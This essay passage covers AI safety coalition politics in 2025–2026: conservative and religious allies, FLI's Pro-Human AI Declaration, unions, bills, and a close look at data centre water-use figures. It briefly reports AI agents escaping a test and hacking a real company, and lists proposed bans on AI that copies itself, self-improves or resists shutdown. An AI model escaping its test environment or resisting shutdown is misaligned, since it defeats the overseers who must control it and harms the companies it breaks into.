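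Habryka disagreed when somebody described Miller as a member of the community in good standing. He said Miller had broken too many norms of reasonable discussion, especially on X. Miller answered that X is for influence and persuasion, which AI safety badly needs. Habryka still found him too aggressive. By then a gunman had killed the conservative activist Charlie Kirk, and Miller refused to accept the word "aggressive" for social media posts on such a day. Habryka, who had written his comment before he heard the news, replied that words can be aggressive too. He had also accused Miller of calling for violence, but a short search turned up nothing that clearly qualified, and he apologised in case he was wrong. Another participant noted that Habryka swore at people on X more often than Miller did.

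One reader raised the moral question: "Do we need to ally with these people?" Someone replied that America had allied with the Soviet Union against Hitler, and that when people offer to help save the world "you hold your nose and shake their hand". The comparison is a good one, but it also shows how hard it is to ally with people without praising them. In 1943 Warner Brothers released *Mission to Moscow*, a film that presented the victims of Stalin's show trials as guilty.

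Others thought the administration was breaking the law and that anyone who helped its supporters was partly complicit. The Argument's writer, who attended NatCon and then a conference for people who want faster building and economic growth, addressed a similar argument to the growth movement. He thought Republicans had been good partners on housing because they believed in property rights and free markets, whereas the nationalist right was united only by the aim of destroying liberalism. A safety researcher who thinks extinction is likely has a stronger reason to work with allies they object to than someone who wants more housing.

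Sceptics also asked what the two sides would work on together. One, citing the concerns listed in the Verge article, doubted that people worried about "UBI-based communism" would support AI safety research, or push for a global agreement with China when some of them wanted America to leave the United Nations. Another reader found the same list encouraging, since most of the items did not involve protecting jobs and conservatives had far more power than AI ethics researchers. A third did not mind what reasons allies had for wanting companies to stop building general AI.

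The most specific prediction came from a commenter who thought that Trump's movement valued loyalty to Trump above any fixed belief, and that "a huge chunk of those allies would evaporate" if he came out in favour of AI. The commenter suspected that many would be satisfied by a chatbot that shared their politics. Religious allies seemed safer to the commenter, who trusted the Catholic Church in particular to be fairly coherent.

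### Trump's supporters in 2026

Trump had publicly supported AI well before this prediction. In his first week back in office he announced Stargate, an enormous data centre project, but NatCon's speakers still attacked the industry. Later that September Senator Josh Hawley, who had spoken at NatCon, introduced a bill with the Democrat Richard Blumenthal that would require developers to submit their most advanced AI systems for federal evaluation.

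Bannon's warnings about AI grew louder. In December 2025, he said that Trump's push for fast, lightly regulated AI would unite left and right against the president, according to AlterNet's *Bannon warns Trump is walking into trap*. AlterNet's *Trump’s former chief strategist now warns* reports that by March he was calling AI "the most dangerous technology in the history of mankind" and forecasting Republican losses in 2026 and 2028.

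In May 2026 more than 60 of Trump's supporters sent him an open letter through Humans First, which describes itself as a conservative social movement but seeks allies on the left. They asked for mandatory testing and government approval of potentially dangerous frontier models before release. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) quotes their warning that such systems can, or soon will, help people to design biological weapons, break into critical infrastructure or manipulate financial markets. The Washington Examiner's *Conservative group urges Trump to test most powerful AI models* reports that they compared the models to nuclear materials and aircraft, which governments already control or certify. They also praised Trump's "strong, principled, and pragmatic leadership".

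The letter asked for far less than Miller had demanded. Companies could keep training more powerful models and using them internally, and would need permission only to release them. But the letter was also more carefully targeted than his talk. It did not cover ordinary software, and a safety researcher could have signed it without claiming anything false.

The Decoder's *MAGA-aligned groups want government oversight of frontier AI models* lists Jason Van Beek of FLI among the signatories, with Bannon, Toscano and Amy Kremer, a veteran Tea Party activist who chairs Humans First. About three dozen were church leaders, according to WCBM's *Trump allies push for government testing, approval of ‘potentially dangerous’ AI systems*, so they made up more than half of the list. Trump's supporters and religious allies were largely the same people here, though the LessWrong commenter had treated them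 as separate groups.

The letter did not achieve its aim. Within days Trump postponed an executive order that would have let companies voluntarily submit models for testing up to 90 days before release. *Tech billionaires convinced Trump to back off an AI executive order* (Kahn, 2026) attributes the delay to phone calls from Elon Musk, Mark Zuckerberg and David Sacks, a venture capitalist and Trump's former adviser on AI. Sacks feared that voluntary testing would turn into licensing. Anthropic and OpenAI had supported the order. In June Trump signed a weaker order that reduced the limit to 30 days and kept participation voluntary.

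On 14 September Trump called the idea that AI might destroy humanity a "hoax", the Associated Press reported. Walker (2026) notes in *Trump Claims the Only AI “Guardrail” Needed Is Himself* that he also called people who warn about AI "traitors", the word Miller had used for the people building it. This was a clear test of the prediction, and Bannon passed it the next day, when he called for tougher restrictions on AI at the Pro-Human Assembly, an event FLI organised, where he shared a stage with the left-wing senator Bernie Sanders.

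By early November, according to Reuters, Trump was saying "I don't mind guardrails", as long as they did not leave America far behind China. Two weeks later he told foreign leaders that his government opposed "any form of robust regulation". The conservative campaign probably does not deserve credit even for the first remark, because by then AI agents had broken into real companies' systems and the heads of the leading AI companies were themselves asking for a slowdown.

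The prediction was therefore wrong about the best-known allies, who stayed, but it may have been more accurate about others. Bannon has his own audience and has survived a public break with Trump before, whereas people with jobs in the administration had more to lose. Axios reported in May that even officials who favoured testing had backed away from requiring approval. Kahn cites an FLI poll in which 79 per cent of Republican voters wanted the government to test models before release and 87 per cent wanted it to be able to block dangerous ones. FLI ran the poll before the "hoax" remark, so it cannot show whether voters followed Trump. Safety organisations had also helped hold the alliance together, so its survival is weaker evidence that conservatives would have kept going on their own.

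The sceptic who doubted that nationalists would support an agreement with China was largely right. *AI alarm brings Bernie, Bannon together at D.C. summit* (Curi, 2026) reports that at the September event, Sanders wanted Trump to negotiate a treaty with Xi Jinping to pause advanced AI, while Bannon wanted to "quarantine" the whole AI industry from the Chinese Communist Party and cut off the party's supply of chips. An alliance with Bannon could help to pass an American testing law, but it would probably make it harder to negotiate the worldwide halt that Miller called for.

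### The Catholic Church

Pope Leo XIV has been the steadier ally, as the commenter expected. Miller had cited him at NatCon for warning that AI posed new challenges to human dignity, justice and labour. Leo's first encyclical, a formal letter on Church teaching issued on 25 May 2026, was on the same subject. PauseAI's *Let's disarm AI, says Pope Leo* highlighted his call for politics "capable of slowing things down when everything is accelerating". Leo thought regulation alone was insufficient and that AI "must be disarmed". He explained that this meant preventing technology from dominating humanity, not rejecting it, a position that a pro-technology campaigner could fully endorse.

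Pressure from Washington does not seem to have moved Pope Leo XIV. America (2026), a Jesuit magazine, reports that Trump's interior secretary, Doug Burgum, mocked the encyclical by saying he had not known that "tech editorializing" was part of a pope's job. Gioino's *Pope Leo XIV on AI's new 'form of domination'* (2026) reports that in August Leo warned Catholic legislators that algorithms were creating a new kind of domination and that AI threatened the family. Two weeks after Trump's "hoax" remark, Leo told journalists on his plane that experts' concerns were not "fake news". The Dialog's *Pope Leo says AI concerns are real* (2026) quotes him as wanting to ensure that AI never reaches "a point where it could destroy humanity". He added that he was not in panic mode, slept at night and was relatively optimistic.

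The Church has also kept talking to the industry. Christopher Olah, a co-founder of Anthropic, attended the encyclical's launch, according to the U.S. bishops' conference's *In first encyclical, Pope Leo urges world to 'disarm' AI* (2026). Catholic Culture's *Pope offers scientists 5 considerations in guiding AI's development* reports that in October Leo advised AI scientists on how the technology should develop, advice that assumes development will go ahead. The interest is mutual. *Pope Leo's first AI encyclical*, posted on LessWrong by a contributor, is a long guide for readers who might find the theology difficult.

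Catholics are divided about a pause. In August 2025 Religion News Service interviewed Brian Patrick Green, an ethicist at Santa Clara University who has worked with both the Vatican and AI developers. He wanted the Church to speed up its moral thinking but not to use its authority to slow the technology down. A Catholic technologist in the same article thought the contest between America and China made a pause unlikely. Opinion may have shifted by September 2026. Gina Christian (2026) reports in *Experts* that two Catholic specialists thought the AI leaders' calls for a slowdown were worth heeding.

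The Church's steadiness also means that it will not give up its other objections to technology. It has explicitly condemned in vitro fertilisation and embryo selection since 1987. The polygenic screening that Miller accepts normally depends on both, as would most plans for the engineered geniuses Yudkowsky hopes for. The Pope has not required agreement on these matters as a condition of working together on AI, and a treaty on frontier models need not mention them. But a law that grouped AI with "transhumanist" technology would put the Church and many of the people who first asked for a pause on opposite sides.

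## The Pro-Human AI Declaration, 2026

In October 2025, seven weeks after Geoffrey Miller spoke at NatCon, FLI published a one-sentence statement. Its signatories called for a ban on developing superintelligence until there was broad scientific consensus that it could be done safely and controllably, and strong public buy-in. Unlike the six-month pause FLI sought in 2023, the ban would have had no time limit and would have let laboratories keep building larger models up to some undefined point.

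The early signatories included the neural network pioneers Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, five Nobel laureates, Apple's co-founder Steve Wozniak, Barack Obama's national security adviser Susan Rice, and Steve Bannon. Dean Ball, who had worked on AI policy in the Trump White House, thought such statements were counterproductive because nobody could turn them into policy. For instance, scientists might never agree that a superintelligence would be safe before somebody had built one. That would be a serious fault in a bill, but FLI mainly wanted to show that people who agreed on little else agreed on this, and it soon tried to find out what else they agreed on.

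### Ninety people in New Orleans

In late January 2026 FLI hosted about 90 people at a hotel in New Orleans for three days. Nguyen (2026) reports in *Inside the secret meeting that led to the AI political resistance* that nobody knew who else was coming until they walked into the room, where church leaders and conservative academics were sitting beside union officials. Max Tegmark, the MIT physicist who co-founded FLI, had invited them after trying out the idea at a smaller meeting in Manhattan.

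FLI deliberately left out the AI industry. At a 2017 conference in Asilomar, California, it had drawn up 23 principles for AI research, which Sam Altman, Elon Musk, Demis Hassabis and Ray Kurzweil endorsed. Emilia Javorsky of FLI told Nguyen that whenever companies attended such events, their interests dominated because they had so much money. Anthony Aguirre, FLI's president, said former colleagues now ran corporations racing to build AGI before their rivals.

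FLI's page for the meeting, which carries a draft of *The Pro-Human AI Declaration*, lists several AI safety people among the participants, including Katja Grace, Holly Elmore and Nate Soares. It also lists Beatrice Fihn, who led the International Campaign to Abolish Nuclear Weapons when it won the Nobel Peace Prize, and Joe Allen of Bannon's *War Room*, who has written a book attacking transhumanism. The Foresight Institute, founded in 1986 to promote nanotechnology and long popular with transhumanists, sent a programme director.

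Aguirre opened with the benefits of AI. According to Richardson, in *Keep the Future Human*, he talked about cancer treatments, drug development and climate solutions, and said that companies were endangering these benefits by trying to replace people instead of giving them better tools. Participants praised AlphaFold, the program that predicts protein shapes, and complained that AI was taking investment away from biotechnology, a complaint few opponents of technology would make.

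Tegmark took the same position when FLI released the declaration on 4 March. Dawn's *Left, right and faithful unite to demand human control over AI* (2026) quotes him on AI's "incredible opportunities to help humanity flourish like never before". He said the companies had instead chosen a "race to replace", since a superintelligence could by definition do every human job.

At least 94 per cent of those at the meeting approved each position in the declaration. This is striking for such a group, though FLI had chosen the guests, and many of the positions are hard to oppose when stated in a single sentence.

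### Which technologies the text would restrict

*The Pro-Human AI Declaration* has 33 principles under five headings, which cover human control of AI, concentrated power, human relationships and childhood, individual freedom, and what AI companies should answer for. Some reporters counted 34, probably because a draft repeated one. Only four deal mainly with superintelligence or the most powerful systems:

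- a ban on developing superintelligence, with the same two conditions for lifting it as in October
- off-switches for powerful systems
- a ban on designing AI that can copy itself, improve itself autonomously, resist shutdown or control weapons of mass destruction
- independent review, before development starts, of highly autonomous systems that people might be unable to control

None of these is a pause on frontier training, though the ban on self-improvement comes closest. Aguirre told the meeting that models such as Anthropic's Claude could already write and improve their own code, and a regulator who counted this as autonomous self-improvement could stop much of what the leading companies do. An equally strict regulator could also ban AlphaZero, a harmless program that taught itself chess by playing against itself.

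About ten of the principles regulate products that people already use. Companies would have to label AI-generated content that people could mistake for human work, test whether their chatbots worsen suicidal thoughts, and stop designing chatbots to be addictive or to exploit children's emotional attachment. AI that does the work of a doctor, lawyer or financial adviser would be held to the same duties of care. Most of the remaining principles concern the power of AI companies and liability for harm, including criminal penalties for some executives.

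Product rules like these could apply to technology that pro-technology campaigners value. FLI and its partners want chatbots tested before release "like drugs", but Yudkowsky grew up believing that slow drug approval in America killed many more people than it saved. People would also have a right to delete their data from training sets and "derived inferences". Depending on how legislators wrote that rule, a hospital might have to retrain a diagnostic model every time a patient withdrew their data. The declaration has no exemption for narrow AI, although it was plainly written with companion chatbots in mind, not AlphaFold.

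### Personhood and "altering humanity"

Under one principle, governments would be forbidden to grant AI systems legal personhood, and developers would be expected not to design systems that deserve it. This conflicts directly with some transhumanist hopes. The question was topical because Anthropic had recently raised the possibility that its AI was conscious. The rule also has a practical purpose, since a company might blame its software for an injury if the law treated the software as a person. Another principle rules out using AI as a "liability shield" in this way.

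The rule against designing AI systems that deserve personhood works well with the rule against granting AI legal personhood, if everyone obeys the first. If a company ignored it and built a system that deserved personhood, the law would still have to deny that system legal personhood. Elmore, who worries that AI systems might be able to suffer, has good reason to support the restriction on building them, but the ban on legal personhood would leave a system that could suffer worse off.

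The rule has no end date either, whereas the ban on superintelligence has conditions for lifting it. Many Extropians hoped to copy their minds into computers, and the 10^38 lives that Bostrom thought a century's delay would prevent are simulated. The declaration does not define "AI system", so a future government could decide that a copied person was one and therefore had no rights.

The preamble also criticizes an influential fringe that "advocates altering or replacing humanity itself". Most people who fear superintelligence would object to replacing humanity, but transhumanists have always proposed altering it, usually beginning with ageing. The PDF version of *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* links, apparently at this point, to "The Merge", a 2017 essay in which Altman predicted that people would combine with machines.

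That version credits the preamble to FLI alone, and its signatories agree only with "the spirit of" the principles that follow, so a transhumanist could sign it honestly. The website prints the preamble without the credit and omits the phrase "the spirit of", so someone who signed there might reasonably be unsure what they had endorsed.

In its press release, *This is What it Means to be Pro-Human* (Hardin, 2026), FLI quoted Michael Toscano of the Institute for Family Studies, who accused Silicon Valley and the federal government of "a transhumanist project to supplant the human person and our families". Conservatives had been saying this at NatCon for some time. It was odder coming from FLI, because Tegmark himself wrote quite hopefully in *Life 3.0* (2017) about how life might redesign its own body and mind and spread through the cosmos. FLI did not say it agreed with Toscano, but it chose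 the quotation, and it did not mention in the press release that some of the people who want to stop superintelligence are transhumanists themselves.

### What each bloc wanted

The website now lists 908 individuals and 313 organisations as signatories. FLI built this support partly by hiring people who knew each constituency, including a moral theologian to work with churches and an organiser to work with unions.

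The Institute for Family Studies wanted protection for marriage, children and family life, which have their own heading in the declaration. The Congress of Christian Leaders has wanted something closer to AI safety. Its president, the evangelical minister Johnnie Moore, co-wrote an open letter to Trump in May 2025 expressing hope that America would lead in AI but warning against unleashing autonomous machines smarter than people that nobody knew how to control. PauseAI and ControlAI got the ban on superintelligence, which is ControlAI's main demand. PauseAI settled for this, although it wants a halt well before superintelligence.

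Meredith Whittaker, the president of the Signal Foundation, also signed. She co-founded the AI Now Institute, whose managing director criticised FLI's 2023 letter for drawing attention away from present harms. A text that covered both present harms and superintelligence was evidently easier for such critics to accept.

Each group could then present the declaration in its own way. Toscano connected it with transhumanism. Ekō, a left-wing campaigning organisation that says it has 23 million members, asked people to sign it, arguing that billionaires were using AI to get richer while energy and healthcare bills rose. Ekō also passed on FLI's pro-technology message to readers who considered themselves "anti-AI", telling them there was a better path, in which trustworthy AI would help to create "unprecedented health".

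### The unions' own terms

Unions gave the declaration much of its political weight, but their main demands concern other issues. The AFL-CIO is the largest federation of American unions, and some of its members welcome data centres because their workers build them. Its Tech Institute signed the declaration but the federation itself did not, and FLI had to correct an announcement that confused the two.

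The Tech Institute also published a supplementary statement that supported the spirit of the principles and set out eight policies of its own, including stronger bargaining rights, copyright protection, training, a voice for workers in AI research, and limits on harmful uses of AI at work. None of the eight concerns superintelligence. The institute stressed that AI has limitations and cannot replace workers' knowledge and experience, while Tegmark warned that the companies' goal was a machine that could do every job. Both could sign the declaration because it contains no prediction of how capable AI will become.

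Randi Weingarten, president of the American Federation of Teachers (AFT), missed the New Orleans meeting but helped draft the text. She told Nguyen that FLI's outlook was remarkably similar to the "common sense guardrails" her union already had for AI in schools. She said her members could push for child safety on their own, but lawmakers would be more nervous if other unions, churches and some political opponents joined in.

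Meanwhile the AFT was making agreements with AI companies. In 2025 it announced a $23 million academy, funded by Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic, to teach teachers how to use AI. The union and its New York City branch later reached an agreement with Microsoft on safety and privacy in schools. *Coxon, Bernie and Bannon unite for "pro-human" AI* (Curi, 2026) describes this agreement as the first of its kind. It is meant to keep students' data out of AI training and give teachers more information about how the technology works. Weingarten called it the type of solution that was appearing while Congress did nothing.

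SAG-AFTRA, the actors' union, has followed a similar course. Its 2023 strike won a contract requiring studios to get an actor's consent to make a digital copy and to pay for it. The union has since signed agreements with companies that sell synthetic voices, so that its members can license their own voices.

Unions that bargain this way expect AI to be around for a long time, and they benefit from the companies staying solvent. A halt to frontier training would not break any of these agreements, but the unions could get most of what they want without a halt, and would then have little reason to spend money on a campaign against superintelligence.

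### The Assembly, the Coalition and Team Human

Three further efforts grew out of the same mood in 2026, and they differ a good deal in what they ask for.

FLI held the Pro-Human Assembly in Washington on 15 September, days after the heads of leading AI companies endorsed a slowdown. The speakers included Bernie Sanders, Bannon, the Republican senator Marsha Blackburn, the Catholic archbishop of San Francisco, the actors Ashley Judd and Joseph Gordon-Levitt, and Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had left Anthropic over safety fears. Their demands differed. Weingarten wanted politicians to promise that safety would be "as important as innovation", while Sanders wanted a pause by treaty. Stan (2026) reports in *Hit the brakes* that Senator Elizabeth Warren backed a pause on advanced AI the next day.

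Megan Garcia, whose son died by suicide after interacting with a chatbot, also spoke. She told Curi that parents would not accept a good version of the Kids Online Safety Act in return for a bad AI law. Offering one group what it wants in exchange for dropping the rest is an obvious way to split the alliance, and Garcia cannot commit its other members to refusing such a deal.

The Pro-Human AI Coalition is more businesslike. Aguirre co-founded it with Frank McCourt, a billionaire whose Project Liberty aims to give people control of their own data, and more than 50 organisations have joined. Its workstreams include policy coordination, cooperation among countries other than the United States and China, and a "pro-human AI stack" of safe and open systems that people could use instead of those the big companies sell. Its publicly stated aims do not include a slowdown. It is the only one of the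 three that sets out to build anything, which might appeal to people who believe in differential technological development.

The Center for AI Safety, which organised the 2023 statement on extinction, started Team Human with YouTube creators who have more than 300 million subscribers between them. Team Human's *Keep Humans in Control of AI* asks people to sign a call for "a global slowdown through international agreements". Governments would track AI chips much as they track the ingredients of nuclear weapons, and an international inspection body would check compliance.

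| Campaign | What it wants to stop or slow | When development could resume |
|---|---|---|
| FLI's 2025 statement | Superintelligence | After scientific consensus on safety and strong public buy-in |
| Pro-Human AI Declaration | Superintelligence, and AI that can copy or autonomously improve itself | Same for superintelligence; no condition for the rest |
| Pro-Human Assembly | No common demand | Not stated |
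| Pro-Human AI Coalition | Nothing specific | Not applicable |
| Team Human | AI development worldwide, and any AI smarter than people | Smarter-than-human AI once scientists agree it is safe and the public agrees |

Team Human therefore goes furthest, although "slowdown" is vaguer than PauseAI's "pause". A company could claim to have slowed down while still training larger models. Team Human is also the easiest of these campaigns for someone who likes technology to join. Its page says AI could be the best thing that ever happens to humanity, and lists the eradication of smallpox through vaccination among the precedents for countries working together. Its best-known names are Mark Rober, a former NASA engineer, and Kurzgesagt, a science channel that has made films in favour of ending ageing.

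The creators gave reasons as varied as those of the marchers in London. One signed because AI agents had escaped from a test in July and hacked a real company, another to protect the environment, and a third to fight misinformation. As with Elmore's coalition, a global slowdown would address the first concern much more than the other two.

### Criticisms

The White House and prominent figures in Silicon Valley have dismissed FLI's work as "doomerism" that would slow innovation and help China. NPR's *Bernie Sanders and Steve Bannon to share a stage to promote* (2026) quotes Mike Johnson, the Republican speaker of the House, who opposed any moratorium on the grounds that it would help China. A more interesting criticism, which applies even if the danger is real, is that the declaration is too vague to commit anyone to much.

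In polling by the Future of Life Institute (FLI), 83 per cent of voters agreed that "Humanity must remain in control", making it the most popular principle. An executive racing to build superintelligence could agree with it too. FLI's *Americans Overwhelmingly Support Pro-Human Principles on AI* (2026) explains that the pollsters gave 1,004 likely voters pairs of opposing statements. Eighty per cent chose human control with strong oversight and limits, and 10 per cent chose fast, lightly regulated AI. Voters did not have to say what they would give up for oversight, such as a medical breakthrough some years earlier, so the poll shows that the principles are attractive but is weak evidence of how people would vote on a law.

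AI's supporters can also call themselves pro-human. Andreessen argued in 2023 that AI would save the world, and anyone who accepts Bostrom's figures on deaths from ageing could argue that developing AI quickly is the most pro-human choice. Mustafa Suleyman, a co-founder of DeepMind who went on to lead Microsoft's AI division, is among the declaration's most prominent signatories. Before signing, in November 2025, he set up a team to build "humanist superintelligence", which he promised would stay under human control. He may sincerely believe that his project fits the spirit of the declaration, but its signatories want nobody to develop superintelligence until scientists and the public agree.

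FLI would presumably answer that principles come first and laws later. Tegmark hopes to get from one to the other by starting with child safety. According to TechCrunch's *A roadmap for AI, if anyone will listen*, he thinks it is the issue most likely to win testing before release, which governments could later extend to wider dangers. A parent who supports testing chatbots for their effect on children is not being tricked, because Tegmark has said publicly what he hopes will follow.

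The strategy may still fail in the way Anton Leicht predicted, with a popular movement that takes up child safety and drops the risk of extinction. Tests for companion chatbots would look for harm to teenagers' mental health. An agency that knew how to run those tests would know very little about whether a frontier model could escape its developers' control, and legislators who had passed one AI testing law might feel they had dealt with the subject.

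Political opponents have also found it easier to sign a text together than to work in one organisation. The Washington Examiner's *From effective altruists to MAGA* describes a meeting of Humans First in a New York church hall in March 2026. Joe Allen spoke for Trump's supporters, and one of the organisers was Jeremy Ornstein, once prominent in the left-wing climate group Sunrise Movement. Exactly a month later, Humans First announced that it was now an organisation of "grassroots conservatives", with Amy Kremer in charge. The declaration's signatories avoid this problem because they don't have to share a budget or a leader.

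### Laws and candidates

FLI planned to spend up to $8 million on advertisements in Iowa, Kentucky, Maine, Michigan and North Carolina. It said people in these states were already feeling AI's economic effects. All five were also electing a senator in November 2026, but FLI, as a charity, could not endorse candidates.

The declaration's clearest early result with a government was a partnership with Florida. In March the state's Republican governor, Ron DeSantis, told state agencies to work with FLI on training for crisis counsellors and a form for reporting harm from AI companions. DeSantis also wanted an AI Bill of Rights that would have required a parent's permission for children to open accounts with companion chatbots. Spitfire News reports that the state senate passed it but the speaker of the Florida House would not allow a vote, although a group from Humans First went to his office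 to demand one. Even protecting children, the least controversial part of the declaration, met opposition, partly because the bill might require people to prove their age online.

Candidates have not gained much from the issue so far. Alex Bores, a New York legislator who wrote the state's law on frontier AI, lost a June congressional primary that centred on AI safety. Gold (2026), in *Progressive groups lay out AI demands for candidates*, reports that Guardrails Action warned politicians in October of "active, mobilized opposition" if they did not commit to safety regulation.

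The boldest legislative proposal came from two of the Assembly's speakers, Sanders and the Democratic congressman Greg Casar. On 3 September they announced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act. Sanders was the first prominent American politician to seek an outright ban, according to Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026). The bill shares much with the declaration, though neither man presented it as a product of the declaration. It would also pause advanced AI development until a new federal regulator had written safety rules, and would direct the government to seek agreements with other countries, according to *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, from Sanders's office.

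The pause is temporary but the ban on superintelligence is permanent. FLI's signatories had asked for a ban that scientists and the public could eventually lift. On Bostrom's view of existential risk, a permanent ban might itself be an existential catastrophe. A later Congress could repeal the law, though, so the ban may not be permanent in practice.

Sanders and Casar's *Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* defines superintelligence as any system that can match human cognitive performance across a broad range of tasks, or that somebody could easily modify to do so. Researchers usually use the word only for AI far more capable than any human. Under the bill's definition, a court could decide that the best chatbots of 2026 already qualify, and the permanent ban would then apply to products that hundreds of millions of people use.

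## Data centre water use and the honesty of repeating allies' claims

The Pro-Human AI Declaration is a list of principles, so people could sign it without vouching for one another's factual claims. Campaigns against data centres rely more on such claims, and one of the most common is that AI is draining water supplies. Some people in AI safety would be glad to see fewer data centres but think this claim is badly exaggerated. They have to decide whether to correct allies who make it, keep quiet, or repeat it themselves.

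### A thousandfold error

A chapter on the environment in Karen Hao's 2025 book *Empire of AI* describes how residents of Cerrillos, a district of Santiago in Chile, fought a data centre that Google wanted to build. Hao, who later led the AI Resist List, wrote that the data centre could use more than a thousand times as much water as the district's population of about 88,000.

Andy Masley, then the head of an effective altruism organisation in Washington, noticed that this could not be right. In *Empire of AI is wildly misleading about AI water use* (2025), he divided the book's figure for the residents' yearly water use, 5,097,946 litres, by the number of residents. That came to about a sixth of a litre per person per day, which is less than people need to drink. He suspected that Hao had mistaken cubic metres for litres.

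Hao (2025) confirmed the error that December. The Chilean government document she had relied on gave its figures in cubic metres but labelled them as litres, which made them 1,000 times too small. Google had told the authorities that the data centre could use 169 litres a second, or about 5.33 billion litres a year. The residents used about 5.10 billion, so the ratio was 1.045, not 1,045. Her corrected sentence says the data centre could use more water than the whole population of Cerrillos. She took full responsibility for not checking whether the document's numbers made sense. Undark (2025), reprinting a WIRED article, reports that she publicly thanked Masley, and he added a note to his article commending her.

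Hao also corrected her claim that AI worldwide could "consume" 1.1 trillion to 1.7 trillion gallons of fresh water a year by 2027. Researchers at the University of California, Riverside, had projected that AI would withdraw that much, mostly through power stations that soon return the water to the river or lake it came from. They expected only about a tenth of it to evaporate.

Hao and Masley still disagree about whether to use the 169 litres, the most Google would have been allowed to take. Masley pointed out that Google's data centres in The Dalles, Oregon, had a similar limit and used about a fifth of it. At that rate the Chilean data centre would have used a fifth as much as the residents of Cerrillos, or 2 to 3 per cent of the water that the local utility sells to about 650,000 people. He therefore put the original error at about 4,500-fold. Hao kept the maximum figure because scientists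 do not agree on how much to discount it, and because companies can later ask for more. Amazon, for example, asked the government of Aragon, Spain, to raise the limit for three data centres by 48 per cent.

### National water use

Masley also argues that AI uses little of America's water. His main figures, which Willison (2025) quotes in *The AI water issue is fake*, are for 2023, when American data centres used 200 to 250 million gallons of fresh water a day and the whole country consumed about 132 billion. The data centres' share was therefore 0.15 to 0.19 per cent, which he rounds to 0.2. Most of them ran ordinary internet services, so AI's own share was smaller.

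Other researchers get different totals, largely because they count different uses of water. Data centres use some directly for cooling, and power stations use more to generate the data centres' electricity. According to Latitude Media's *Data centers' hidden water footprint is linked to the grid*, Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory estimated that data centres consumed 17 billion gallons directly in 2023 and 12 times as much indirectly. The total is about 600 million gallons a day, more than twice Masley's figure.

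Hydroelectric dams probably explain most of the gap. Masley says that in similar studies, evaporation from the lakes behind dams makes up about two thirds of the total, and he thinks counting it is misleading because the lakes also collect rain. Removing that share would reduce 600 million to 200 million.

Two newer studies give totals of a similar size. Gianluca Guidi and Francesca Dominici at Harvard estimated that 472 large American data centres use about 300 billion litres of water a year, roughly three quarters of it to generate their electricity (Salata Institute, *Study maps water footprint of AI data centers*, 2026). *Small Bottle, Big Pipe* (Han, Li and colleagues, 2026) projected direct use in 2030.

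| Estimate | What it counts | Million gallons a day | Share of 132 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Berkeley Lab, 2023 | Cooling only | 47 | 0.04% |
| Masley, 2023 | All data centres | 200–250 | 0.15–0.19% |
| Guidi and Dominici, 2026 | Cooling and electricity, 472 large sites | 217 | 0.16% |
| Berkeley Lab, 2023 | Cooling and electricity, including dams | about 600 | 0.5% |
| Han and colleagues, 2030 | Cooling only | 164–301 | 0.12–0.23% |

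Masley is less careful in one comparison that Willison also quotes. He says AI data centres used as much water in 2023 as the lifestyles of 25,000 Americans, at 422 gallons a day each. That is about 10.5 million gallons a day, a fifth of what all data centres used for cooling but only a twentieth of his own total. He seems to have left out the water used to generate AI's electricity while counting the water used to make everything an American buys. AI's share would still be tiny if he had included the water for electricity.

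### Local shortages and growth

National averages cannot show whether a particular town has enough water. Han and colleagues accept that the yearly totals are modest but argue that the problem is demand on the hottest days. Many data centres cool themselves by evaporating water, and such a site often uses six times its daily average on its peak day, and sometimes more than ten times. A utility has to build pipes and treatment works for that day, even if much of that capacity goes unused for the rest of the year.

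Few utilities have much spare capacity. In the latest national survey, from 2006, those serving between 10,000 and 50,000 people had an average spare treatment capacity of 0.84 million gallons a day. A data centre with 100 megawatts of computing equipment, which is small by current standards, generally needs 0.5 to 2.5 million gallons a day at its peak. When one developer asked for 6 million gallons a day in Newton County, Georgia, a representative of the water authority said, "we just don't have the water". Han and colleagues estimate that American data centres will need 697 to 1,451 million gallons a day of new capacity by 2030 if they keep using water as they did in 2024, compared with New York City's average supply of about 1,000 million.

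This partly justifies Hao's use of the permitted maximum, which is a poor guide to a data centre's yearly water use but is close to what the local utility must be ready to supply.

Generating electricity for data centres also uses water in other places. A source quoted by Latitude Media says that much of this electricity comes from areas exposed to drought. A white paper from the University of Texas at Austin estimates that data centres and their power supply accounted for about 0.4 per cent of Texas's water use in 2025, but a much higher share in areas that are short of water.

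These numbers will also grow. Smith, Hubbard and colleagues (2026), in *United States Data Center Energy Usage Report*, expect data centres to use 649 terawatt-hours of electricity in 2030, up from 192 in 2024. If water use grew in proportion, Masley's 0.2 per cent would become about 0.7 per cent. Water use may well grow more slowly than that, because companies can cool with less water. ITIF, a think tank that generally favours new technology, says in *The Data Center Water Problem Is Soluble* (2026) that new systems cool better with little or no water.

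Cooling a data centre without water takes more electricity. One large company expects evaporative cooling to cut its new Louisiana data centres' power demand by 25 to 35 per cent when the grid is under the most strain. A town that insists on waterless cooling may therefore protect its reservoir but put more load on its power lines.

Water use is also a weak argument for slowing AI, because companies can fix the problem and build anyway. AI is not draining the country's water, though some data centres would need more water in August than their towns can spare.

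### Masley's case against using the statistics

Masley is very worried about advanced AI, and people often ask him why he does not go along with the water claims for the sake of safety. He answered in a 2026 essay. He was unsure whether the backlash against data centres helps or harms AI safety, but leaned towards thinking it was neutral or somewhat harmful, partly because he expected state bills to stop construction to do little to slow the training of frontier models.

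One reason is that, in his view, the claims lead people to underestimate AI. He kept meeting people who had never tried a chatbot because they had heard that it was terrible for the environment. He thinks it is hard to believe both that a prompt is a shocking waste and that it does something powerful, so people who accept the first tend to dismiss AI as useless and see no reason to fear what it might become.

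Repeating bad statistics could also damage the credibility of AI safety researchers, who already ask the public to accept something that sounds like science fiction. Masley argues that listeners will reasonably suspect that the extinction argument is another trick, or that its supporters think the emergency excuses them from ordinary rules. He was hurt last year when a panellist asked whether effective altruists were just "hopping on the AI bandwagon", because he had worried about AI since 2016 and been ridiculed for it.

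He also thinks nobody understands the risks well enough to manipulate the public towards a conclusion. He imagines someone in the 1930s who infers from the discovery of the neutron that nuclear weapons are coming. That person needs an open debate that can change course as evidence arrives, and tricking people into taking a side makes such a debate harder. Bad arguments would also attract recruits who do not check them.

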